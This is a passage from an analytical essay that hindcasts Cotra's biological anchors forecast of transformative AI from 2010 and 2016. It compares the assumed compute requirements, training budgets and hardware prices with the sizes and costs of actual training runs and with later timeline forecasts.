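"Never" here means at no future date. With a flat budget, no term in the sum grows after 2070, when hardware prices stop falling. In the all-slow case from 2010, the sum stops at 25.8, more than ten orders of magnitude short.

In the 2010 run, changing only the budget path moves the forecast date from 2057 to 2041 or leaves no date at all. Changing the hardware assumption has about as large an effect. Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference unless the forecaster also raises the limit on total progress, because the central run has already reached that limit of five orders of magnitude by the time it meets the requirement.

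### Dates with the estimates of the time

A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 would have used estimates of the brain's computation or of evolution's, because Cotra's compute requirement did not exist yet. The two kinds of estimate give very different dates.

| Vantage year | Requirement (FLOP) | Slow inputs | Central inputs | Fast inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1e22 | 2041 | 2019 | 2015 |
| | 1e27 | Never | 2029 | 2020 |
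| | 1e31 | Never | 2038 | 2025 |
| 2016 | 1e25 | 2036 | 2025 | 2021 |
| | 1e31 | 2066 | 2040 | 2028 |
| | 1e41 | Never | After 2100 | 2050 |

The central forecast from 2010 is 2029, 28 years earlier than with Cotra's requirement. It now looks rather good, since Astral Codex Ten puts the range of current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but it rests on two errors that offset each other. The requirement was far too low, and the budget was far too small. The central budget for 2029 is only about $700,000, less than Cotra's estimate of what DeepMind had spent on AlphaStar ten years earlier.

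The lowest requirement for 2010 has already proved too low. AlphaStar used ten times as much computation as Moravec's figure implies, with better algorithms than anyone had in 2010, but it could only play StarCraft.

The central date moves from 2029 in the 2010 forecast to 2040 in the 2016 forecast. Most of the delay comes from a higher compute requirement, because the 2016 forecaster gives weight to the amount of computation needed to repeat evolution. If the 2016 forecaster had kept the 2010 requirement of 1e27 FLOP, the date would have been 2030.

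The forecasts range from 2015 to never when the model is run from 2010, and from 2021 to never when it is run from 2016. The results in the corners of the table are unlikely because they require every input to err in the same direction. Even so, a forecaster who took the literature of the time seriously had little reason to trust any single date.

### Which year's algorithms the requirement assumes

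The 2016 forecast of 2030 uses the same requirement as the 2010 forecast, 1e27 FLOP, and so leaves out six years of algorithmic progress. If 1e27 was right for 2010 algorithms, then at the central rate of progress the requirement would have fallen to about 1e26 by 2016, and the forecast should have been 2028.

A forecaster has to choose between restating the requirement and reusing it. To restate it, the forecaster fixes it for the algorithms of a particular year and raises or lowers it for every other year. To reuse it, the forecaster assumes that the algorithms available in any year fall short of the brain by the same factor.

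Cotra's text supports restating her distribution for an earlier year. The distribution applies to 2020 architectures and algorithms, and she notes that the distributions for later years will put more probability on small amounts of computation. A distribution for 2010 or 2016 must then put less probability on small amounts.

The 2010 forecaster's assumption about how fast algorithms improve in the 2010s affects the forecast date only by using up part of the five-order limit. If algorithms improve by r orders of magnitude a year, moving the 2020 requirement back to 2010 adds 10r orders of magnitude to it, and algorithmic progress between 2010 and 2020 then removes the same amount. The fast cases in the first table of variations don't reflect this, because they keep the requirement restated at the central rate. Restating it at the fast rates moves the 2010 date from 2032 to 2035 and the 2016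 date from 2033 to 2034.

The size of the adjustment is also doubtful. Restating the requirement for 2010 multiplies it by about 30, but 30 times as much computation seems unlikely to have made up for everything researchers learned in that decade. Yudkowsky raises this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He calculates that Cotra's halving time implies AI became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 could reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with 50 times the computation, and could reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times what AlphaGo used. He finds this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

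Cotra gives a partial answer in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, where she distinguishes steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. A halving time describes only incremental progress. If the 2010s also contained a breakthrough, the true requirement with 2010 algorithms was much higher than 3e36. A requirement ten times higher would move the 2010 forecast from 2057 to 2062, and one a thousand times higher would move it to 2098.

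Reusing the requirement avoids having to guess how much algorithms improved, and it may be closer to what a forecaster would have done. Cotra's neural network anchors start from the brain's computing power and add an allowance for how sophisticated architectures seemed in 2020. To estimate the allowance, Cotra compared human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, though the allowance she finally used was one order of magnitude. David Schneider-Joseph, in a reader comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), argues that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

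He is right about the allowance, which isn't tied to any particular year's algorithms, but it is only one part of the requirement. The data term in Cotra's formula reflects algorithms from around 2020, because it is based on measurements of networks from that time. Older methods would have given different measurements.

If forecasters reuse the same requirement each year, the forecast keeps changing. To isolate the effect, suppose that forecasters in five different years all know Cotra's paths for hardware prices and budgets, all expect algorithms to improve by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and differ only in when they make the forecast.

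| Year of the forecast | Date if the requirement is restated | Date if 1e35 FLOP is reused |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2047 | 2044 |
| 2016 | 2047 | 2046 |
| 2020 | 2047 | 2047 |
| 2030 | 2047 | 2052 |
| 2040 | 2047 | 2056 |

Forecasters who reuse the same compute requirement ignore all the algorithmic progress made before the year of their forecast. Each year they wait omits another 0.12 orders of magnitude of progress. While the budget is still rising quickly, effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so the forecast date for transformative AI moves about four months later with each year of waiting. Once the budget reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows more slowly, and the date moves almost six months later each year. The remaining time until transformative AI still shrinks, but by less than a year for each year that passes.

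This gets worse the faster algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten cites recent annual growth of 3.6 times in training computation and three times in algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, the date would recede by five or six months a year, even while budgets were growing quickly.

In the actual hindcasts, reusing 1e35 FLOP gives 2049 from 2010 and 2055 from 2016, so the forecast date moves six years later over six years. Restating that figure gives 2057 and 2059, and this delay of only two years comes from the other inputs. The restated dates test Cotra's number better because they hold the difficulty of the task fixed. They are less faithful as hindcasts, since no forecaster in 2010 could have known what 2020 algorithms would need.

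### The spread around the central date

Cotra's result was a distribution of dates, rather than the single date that a single requirement gives. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, reports that it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Producing a similar distribution for 2010 or 2016 begins with taking the median of each anchor, adjusting it for older algorithms, and combining it with the central inputs.

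| Anchor | Weight | From 2010 | From 2016 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2034 | 2033 | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 2041 | 2042 | 2036 |
| Genome | 10% | 2049 | 2050 | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2054 | 2055 | 2046 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 2098 | After 2100 | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10% | After 2100 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

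The 2020 column limits algorithmic gains to five orders of magnitude, as the hindcasts do. The limit affects only the evolution anchor, which becomes affordable in about 2070 without it.

The first four anchors arrive five to nine years later than in the 2020 forecast. The long horizon anchor arrives about four decades later, because it requires more spending than a corporate research department would ever approve. The earlier forecasts are therefore much more lopsided than Cotra's, with a cluster of dates in the middle of the century and then a long gap.

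Cotra's published percentiles allow a rough estimate of the probabilities. She gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, when effective compute in the simplified model is about 2e29 FLOP, which implies a 10% chance that 2e29 FLOP is enough. The equivalent amount for older algorithms becomes affordable in 2037 in the 2010 run and in 2036 in the 2016 run. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from almost 80% to about 70% in the 2010 run and 65% in the 2016 run.

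The simplified model reproduces Cotra's median of 2052 only if it requires 3e35 FLOP and limits algorithmic gains to three orders of magnitude. The same 3e35 FLOP gives 2059 from 2010 and 2062 from 2016, so the hindcast medians are probably two or three years later than the central dates above.

The full model also caps the compute a dollar can buy at 1e24 FLOP. The central 2010 run reaches that cap in 2060, too late to affect its date of 2057, but the cap would push the long horizon anchor from 2098 into the 22nd century.

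Two of Cotra's judgements would have looked different in an earlier year. Because no company had yet built a transformative model, she ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and discounted those up to 1e27. She reports that this removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon anchor's, and she counted it as a reason to give the lifetime anchor a low weight. In 2010 the largest training run used about 1e18 FLOP, so the same rule would have stopped at 1e22 and left the anchors unchanged. The argument was also weaker then. The fact that nobody had built transformative AI for $1,000 is little evidence about what $1 million would have bought, because hardly anyone had tried. Without the correction, the lifetime anchor's median becomes affordable two years earlier, in 2032 when the model is run from 2010 and in 2031 when it is run from 2016, and the anchor would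 probably deserve more weight.

The other judgement is the 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra thought 25% was also defensible. She favoured the lower figure partly because machine learning had already made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control with far less computation than evolution used. A forecaster in 2010 had seen much less of this progress and might well have chosen 25%. Judging by her percentiles, each order of magnitude of effective compute around the median adds eight to ten percentage points to the probability that the compute is enough. Moving from 10% to 25% would therefore raise the median requirement by an order of magnitude or slightly more, which would delay the median date by at least five years in the 2010 forecast and at least six in the 2016 forecast.

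So the earlier forecaster has reasons to make both tails fatter. This doesn't include uncertainty about prices, algorithms and budgets, which is at least as large, as the table of variations shows. Hadshar's median of about 2090, based on superforecasters' inputs from 2022, is about thirty years later than either hindcast, although the superforecasters had six more years of evidence than the 2016 forecaster.

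### Whether earlier runs also point to 2050

In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one character, an imaginary Open Philanthropy, says the report tries to show that the same methodology, applied in earlier years, "would also have pointed to around 2050".

Yudkowsky invented the line for a fictional speaker, so it is not evidence that Cotra ran such a test. He signals this later in the dialogue. The character insists that the model does a great job of matching the past, and when the Yudkowsky of the dialogue asks how, Yudkowsky replaces the answer with a note that he cannot predict what Open Philanthropy would say. Holden Karnofsky, who was running the real Open Philanthropy, warned in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that readers could easily get a wrong impression of the report from the dialogue.

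The fictional claim is roughly right, assuming the forecaster somehow has Cotra's requirement. The central dates are 2057 for the 2010 run and 2059 for the 2016 run. Reusing the requirement gives 2049 and 2055, and letting budgets rise to 1% of GDP gives 2041 and 2043. All six dates are within ten years of 2050.

The central 2010 forecast and Cotra's both give dates in the middle of the century, but only because large differences between their inputs cancel out. In 2047, when Cotra's inputs reach 1e35 FLOP, a dollar buys about 25 times as much computation in the 2010 forecast as she expected, but the training budget is about 4,000 times smaller, at $110 million against her $450 billion. With the requirement that a 2010 forecaster would more likely have used, the forecast date is 2029.

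Yudkowsky also explains 2050 by a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's median fits this rule almost exactly, but the hindcasts do not. With her requirement, the central dates are 47 years away in 2010 and 43 years away in 2016. With the estimates of the time, they are 19 and 24 years away.

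## What outcome the forecasts should be scored against

With Cotra's requirement, the 2010 hindcast gives 2057. Whether that is a bad forecast depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows yet. A forecaster can wait for the event or use current forecasts as a provisional answer. Another option is to score the model's prediction for the size of the largest training run, which researchers can already estimate. The apparent error differs greatly depending on which outcome is used.

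### Transformative AI as Cotra defined it

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) gives Cotra's median as his main example of the bad timelines that he thinks guided Open Philanthropy's grants. He describes it as a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 30 years away. AGI usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who used to work at Epoch AI, replied on 25 December 2025 that Cotra had forecast something more specific. In the passage he quotes, she defines "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" in terms of economic growth. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She defines transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth is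 now 2 to 3% a year, so it would have to reach 20 to 30%. At 20%, the economy doubles in just under four years. Cotra calls this "a very extreme standard" and notes that most economists think even 6% is implausible this century.

Barnett concludes that nothing has falsified the report's timelines and that a median of about 2050 is still reasonable. His own median for the same event was about 2045. Another commenter, titotal, similarly said that nobody can call the AGI forecasts bad before AGI arrives.

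They are right that the forecast has not been refuted, but this is a weak defence because it would apply equally to a median of 2300. Barnett's date of 2045 is more informative because someone who follows the field closely had seen the AI of late 2025 and still put Cotra's event only about seven years earlier than she did.

The definition will also be hard to apply. It depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable, which no statistical office measures. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most office work but growth is 5%. People could disagree about whether transformative AI hasn't arrived, or exists but is being held back by regulation and slow adoption. Actual growth would be easier to observe, but it would give a later date than the one the model forecasts, which is when somebody can afford the training run.

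Even an agreed arrival date would be only one observation for scoring a whole probability distribution. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Arrival in 2028 would count against the model but wouldn't refute it, because events with a probability of 8% sometimes happen. Arrival then would count more heavily against the hindcasts, which don't reach a 10% chance until 2036 or 2037.

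### Current forecasts as a provisional date

People who already call Cotra's date wrong are mostly comparing it with newer forecasts. The dates in those forecasts are much earlier, but none of them is for a tenfold acceleration in growth.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It also forecasts AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

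| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
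| Barnett | Transformative AI in Cotra's sense | Median about 2045 |

The first three rows give similar dates for different events. A superhuman AI researcher need not have the broad range of abilities in Hassabis's definition, and it could exist inside one company for months with little effect on world output. AI that dominates top experts comes closest to Cotra's definition because it could automate all white-collar work, but growth of 20 to 30% would probably also require a lot of physical work to happen faster.

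The gap between 2028 and 2045 therefore comes partly from the definitions and partly from when people made the forecasts. After Barnett wrote, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November.

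A provisional date can move quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, shortened his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Shifts of a year or two matter little for a forecast that may be off by almost thirty years, but they matter a lot for the 2010 forecast that uses the brain estimates of the time and gives 2029.

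Another problem is that the AI Futures Project's model is similar to Cotra's. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They base this requirement on measurements of current AI systems, which is much better than basing it on biology, but scoring a hindcast against the result still partly means comparing two models of the same type. The November update is less open to this objection because it relies most on METR's estimate.

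Toby Ord, then of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used current forecasts as the standard in his own reply to Yudkowsky. In 2017 he had asked colleagues to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord thinks these "have held up well", and most of them have when measured against the forecasts of late 2026. The middle value, 2034, is closer to those forecasts than either of the central 2016 hindcasts, 2040 and 2059. His colleagues' judgement therefore seems to have been more accurate than the model, though eight people at one institute are a small sample.

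### The same forecast with three true dates

The next table scores the central 2010 forecast against three possible arrival dates for transformative AI: 2028, which is near the current forecasts; 2045, which Barnett expects; and 2035, which is between the two. The shortfall is the gap between the effective compute required and the amount that would be affordable by the arrival date under the forecast.

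| True date | Error of the 2057 forecast (Cotra's requirement) | Shortfall in that forecast (orders of magnitude) | Error of the 2029 forecast (requirement of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29 years too late | 9.9 | 1 year too late |
| 2035 | 22 years too late | 6.5 | 6 years too early |
| 2045 | 12 years too late | 2.2 | 16 years too early |

For 2028, the forecast's price-performance is 18.24, its budget 5.71 and its algorithmic gain 2.70. They add up to 26.65, which is 9.85 below the required 36.5.

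The true date also determines which forecast looks better. The 2029 forecast is closer than the 2057 one only if the true date falls before 2043. The two forecasts share every input except the requirement, so anyone who picks a true date has partly decided whether Cotra's requirement improved on the older estimates.

Measuring the error in years is misleading here as well. If the true date is 2028 instead of 2045, the error in years is about 2.4 times as large, but the shortfall is 4.5 times as large. Effective compute grows slowly in the forecast after 2043, so the last years before 2057 add little to the shortfall.

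### The size of the largest training run

The model also predicts how many FLOP the largest training run will use each year, by multiplying price-performance by the training budget and leaving out the term for algorithms. For 2025, in log10 units, the central 2010 inputs give 17.70 + 5.26 = 22.96, or 9e22 FLOP. The 2016 inputs give 17.35 + 6.35 = 23.70, or 5e23. Cotra's give 17.6 + 9.0 = 26.6, or 4e26. For 2020, her starting point is AlphaStar's $1 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar.

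Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. It also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Dividing 5e26 by five for each of five years gives about 1.6e23 FLOP for 2020, and the range of growth rates gives 6e22 to 5e23. The central estimate is between AlphaStar's 1e23 and the roughly 3e23 that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model published in 2020.

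| Inputs | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, central | 2e21 | 9e22 | 2e23 |
| 2010, slow to fast | 2e19 to 2e24 | 9e19 to 2e27 | 1e20 to 9e27 |
| 2016, central | 2e22 | 5e23 | 1e24 |
| 2016, slow to fast | 3e21 to 2e23 | 8e21 to 2e26 | 1e22 to 7e26 |
| 2020, Cotra | 1e23 | 4e26 | 7e26 |
| Largest known run | about 2e23 | 5e26 | 5e26 (still Grok 4) |

The central 2010 forecast is too low by about two orders of magnitude in 2020 and 3.7 in 2025. The 2016 forecast is too low by one order of magnitude in 2020 and three in 2025, so six more years of evidence improved accuracy surprisingly little. In both forecasts the largest training run roughly doubles every year, while the largest real run grew fivefold a year. The forecast using the fast 2010 inputs is too high, but the one using the fast 2016 inputs is still almost three times too low by 2025.

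Some of the gap may come from the rough starting values. If the largest run of 2016 was 1e22 FLOP rather than 1e21, the error in 2025 falls from three orders of magnitude to two.

Cotra's figure for the compute used in the largest training run of 2025 is within about 25% of the estimate for Grok 4, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of these runs. On this evidence, whatever went wrong with her median of 2052 did not come from underestimating the largest run in the first five years. Her price and budget inputs could still both be wrong if their errors cancelled out, and checking them separately requires the dollar cost of the runs.

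The figures for 2026 are less settled. As of September 2026, Grok 4 still held the record for training compute, although fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5e27 FLOP by then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes an earlier pause to cheaper ways of improving models, such as training them to reason, and to heavy spending on experiments with more efficient training methods.

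In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, in many cases much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. The statement appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because McCandlish said only "most". He guesses 3e26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5e27 for a run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027.

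Nesov's reply also shows that outside estimates can be far off. He had thought that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3e26 FLOP, at least three times what he now considers likely for several of them. Companies often publish no figure at all, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns that models become public some time after their training, though Epoch thinks the largest ones usually do become known. An error of three or even ten times would matter for judging Cotra's inputs, but it could not explain why the central forecasts from 2010 and 2016 miss by factors of about 5,500 and 1,000 in 2025.

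### Separating the inputs from the requirement

An arrival date cannot show which part of a forecast was wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the 2010 forecaster may have predicted the growth of effective compute correctly but set the requirement far too high, at 3e36 FLOP with 2010 algorithms when about 4e26 would have been enough. Or the requirement may have been right, and effective compute grew by ten more orders of magnitude than expected. Any combination of the two errors between these extremes would fit the date equally well. The same is true for arrival in 2035 or 2045, though the errors would be smaller.

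The predicted size of a training run does not depend on how much compute transformative AI is assumed to require. Two forecasters in 2010 who agreed on prices and budgets would both have predicted a run of 9e22 FLOP in 2025, even if one thought 1e22 FLOP was enough for transformative AI and the other thought it would take 1e41. The shortfall of 3.7 orders of magnitude must therefore come from prices, budgets or their starting values, and it will be the same whenever transformative AI arrives.

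Cotra's forecast is slightly less independent of her beliefs about the requirement. Her budget for 2040 assumes that a transformative model is within reach, so those beliefs could have influenced it. Her figure for 2025 came from the growth of recent runs and hardly depends on them.

Scoring the forecasts against the size of the largest training run leaves algorithmic progress untested, and McCandlish's figures suggest that this is a serious gap. If models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP can advance the frontier more than a year after a run of 5e26, the largest run is a poor guide to how capable AI has become. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and calls the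 measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the biological anchors model doesn't predict loss, so the hindcasts can't be scored against Kaplan's record, and algorithmic progress needs a separate test.

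## The view that training budgets account for most of the error

The central forecasts from 2010 and 2016 fall short of the largest training run of 2025 by factors of about 5,500 and 1,000, and the dollar cost of the runs shows that budgets were the main cause. One hypothesis is that budgets might also explain most of the error in the late affordability dates, 2057 and 2059, though nobody appears to have argued this for 2010 or 2016. It has some support from Epoch AI, which finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

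### What the largest runs cost

Few training runs from the early years have dollar estimates, so the costs here are FLOP estimates divided by the hindcasts' own figures for FLOP per dollar. The largest 2010 run in Epoch AI's list of notable models is a language model from Johns Hopkins University, at 5.4e16 FLOP. At 1e15 FLOP per dollar, it cost about $50. The largest 2016 run is Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6e21 FLOP, or $660,000 at that year's 1e16 FLOP per dollar. The hindcasts' starting budgets were therefore about twenty times too high for 2010, at $1,000, and six or seven times too low for 2016, at $100,000.

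Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated later costs in more detail. They took 45 models that were each among the ten largest when released and calculated the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. For each training run, they counted the share of that value the run used up and added the cost of electricity. They estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, doubling about every nine months.

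Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, based on an estimated 246 million chip-hours at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, from depreciation and electricity, gives the same figure, but both use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests largely on vague public statements by xAI. The record seems to have changed little since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts it from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, when it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

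The table compares these costs with the growing budget paths that were plausible at the time. The flat path stays at $1,000 in the 2010 forecast and at $100,000 in the 2016 forecast. The high path is the same in both forecasts.

| Year | Largest run | Estimated cost | Central path from 2010 | Central path from 2016 | High path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Johns Hopkins language model | $50 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
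| 2016 | GNMT | $660,000 | $8,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million | $32,000 | $400,000 | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | $91,000 | $1.1 million | $22 million |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $180,000 | $2.3 million | $100 million |

From 2016 onwards, actual spending was two to seven times higher than even the high path. That path's growth rate of 2.15-fold a year was nearly right, but the central paths, which double every two years, grew much too slowly.

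These costs are rough. The GPT-3 figure is an estimate by the cloud provider Lambda, reported in Fortune (2024). The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, which is at least two and a half times the estimate of Cottier and colleagues. They also calculate that buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost $800 million, and they consider their figures for models trained on graphics cards accurate only to within a factor of three or four. The discrepancies can be larger for earlier runs. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, cost $600,000, but the FLOP in Epoch AI's list would have cost only about $50,000 at the 2016 hindcast's prices. Still, no choice of accounting method would close the gaps in 2025, when the central path from 2010 is too low by a factor of about 2,700 and the one from 2016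 by more than 200.

### How much of the miss belongs to budgets

Dividing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP by $490 million gives about 1e18 FLOP per dollar. The forecast for 2025 was 5e17 in the 2010 hindcast and 2e17 in the 2016 hindcast, so both were fairly accurate on prices. The errors divide as follows, in orders of magnitude.

| Vantage year | Miss on the largest run of 2025 | Part from price-performance | Part from the budget |
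|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Budgets account for about 90% of the first error and nearly 80% of the second. In the 2016 forecast, 0.8 of the 2.3 comes from the low starting budget and the other 1.5 from slow growth. In the 2010 forecast, the starting budget was too high, which offset part of the error in growth.

The effect on the affordability date is also large. If the 2010 forecaster had known that the budget would be $490 million in 2025, and had expected it to double every 2.5 years after that, as Cotra did, the sum for 2025 would have been 28.6 instead of 25.2. It would then have grown by 0.45 a year and reached the required 36.5 in 2043 instead of 2057. The same substitution moves the 2016 forecast from 2059 to 2045.

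Whether fourteen years is "most of the error" depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045, as Barnett expects, correcting the budget removes the whole error from both forecasts and makes the 2010 one two years early. If it arrives in 2028, the correction removes only about half of the 2010 forecast's 29-year error. Measured in effective compute, the budget accounts for only about a third of the 2028 shortfall, which the correction shrinks from 9.9 orders of magnitude to 6.5.

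All of this assumes Cotra's requirement. A forecaster in 2010 would more likely have taken a requirement of 1e27 FLOP from the brain literature. That gives a central date of 2029, or 2024 with the real budgets. Transformative AI did not arrive by the end of 2024, so using the real budgets makes this forecast less accurate.

### What *AI and Compute* would have changed

Evidence against the central paths was available well before GPT-3. Hadshar gives the doubling time in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* as 3.6 months, which means the compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year. If hardware contributed 0.15 orders of magnitude of that annual growth, spending was growing about sevenfold a year.

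A forecaster who extended this trend from $600,000 in 2017 would have expected a training run to cost about $200 million in 2020, more than $1 billion in 2021 and 1% of American GDP in 2024. The 2020 figure is about forty times what GPT-3 cost. Hadshar notes that later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months. With that doubling time, the same extrapolation gives $14 million for 2020 and $2.5 billion for 2025, which are still too high, but only by factors of three and five.

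So the post would have replaced a large underestimate with an overestimate, which causes much less error in the affordability date. Either extrapolation reaches the spending ceiling by about 2030. With the other 2016 inputs unchanged, the affordability date becomes 2043, the same as on the high path, because the ceiling keeps the faster path from bringing the date any earlier.

A diligent forecaster might have seen the trend by the end of 2016, though not in 2010, when it did not yet exist. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, used 4.7e17 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. GNMT used 14,000 times as much four years later, a doubling every three and a half months. The FLOP estimates were made later, but many of the papers behind them were already public. The central path for 2016 therefore looks partly like a failure to collect data.

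### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best available test of how accurately careful people forecast training budgets, and of how much that accuracy matters to Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk and related fields. The forecasters exchanged arguments in teams, and each team wrote up its reasons. Three of the questions correspond roughly to inputs in the biological anchors model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar's date of about 2090 is based on their median answers.

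| Input or output | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 |
| Doubling time of that spending afterwards | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 7e17 in 2024 | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Halving time of the FLOP needed, from better algorithms | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |
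| Chance that the required compute is affordable by 2030 | about 3% | about 8% |
| By 2050 | about 20% | about 46% |
| By 2100 | about 60% | about 78% |

Of these inputs, the slower growth in spending contributed most to the difference in output. The slower fall in hardware prices also contributed a good deal. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though their question covered only image classification.

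With Cotra's inputs, the simplified 2020 model gives a date of 2047. Lowering only the starting budget, to $35 million in 2024, moves the date to 2051. Keeping her $1 billion starting budget but doubling it every 8.4 years moves it to 2054. Both budget changes together move it to 2059, while the slower fall in hardware prices alone moves it to 2052.

The budget forecasts have done badly. GPT-4 already cost more than $35 million in 2023. An 8.4-year doubling time implies that the most expensive run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, and Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025. The reasons Hadshar reports help explain why the forecasts missed. Many forecasters multiplied the current cost of a large run by a modest factor. Some argued that costs had held steady at around $10 million for several years, or that companies had been spending for status. Those with higher forecasts tended to start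 from what a company or a national megaproject could afford and assume that spending would rise quickly towards it. A forecaster in 2010 would have faced almost the same choice between assuming flat spending and assuming a fast rise, with far less evidence.

This is good evidence that able forecasters underestimate budgets. It is weaker evidence about where the error in a 2010 or 2016 forecast lies, because Hadshar compared two sets of inputs with each other, not with the true values. The result also depends on Cotra's requirement. Hadshar points out that with a low enough requirement, the superforecasters' inputs would still be consistent with very short timelines. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model's output. Their inputs imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median was 3.75% when the organisers asked them about it directly, defining it as a year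 of more than 15% growth.

### What the spending ceiling does to the argument

The main objection to blaming budgets is that the starting level of spending hardly affects the median year if the forecast lets spending rise quickly towards 1% of GDP, as the high path does. Spending then reaches that ceiling before the median year, whatever level it starts from.

Only the starting budget varies in the next table. Hardware and algorithms keep their central 2010 inputs, and the budget grows tenfold every three years up to the ceiling. The 10% column uses the 10th percentile of Cotra's distribution, 2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the last column uses 1e35 FLOP.

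| Budget in 2010 | Year it reaches 1% of GDP | Year of the 10% chance | Affordability date for 1e35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2040 | 2032 | 2041 |
| $1,000 | 2036 | 2030 | 2041 |
| $1 million | 2027 | 2025 | 2041 |

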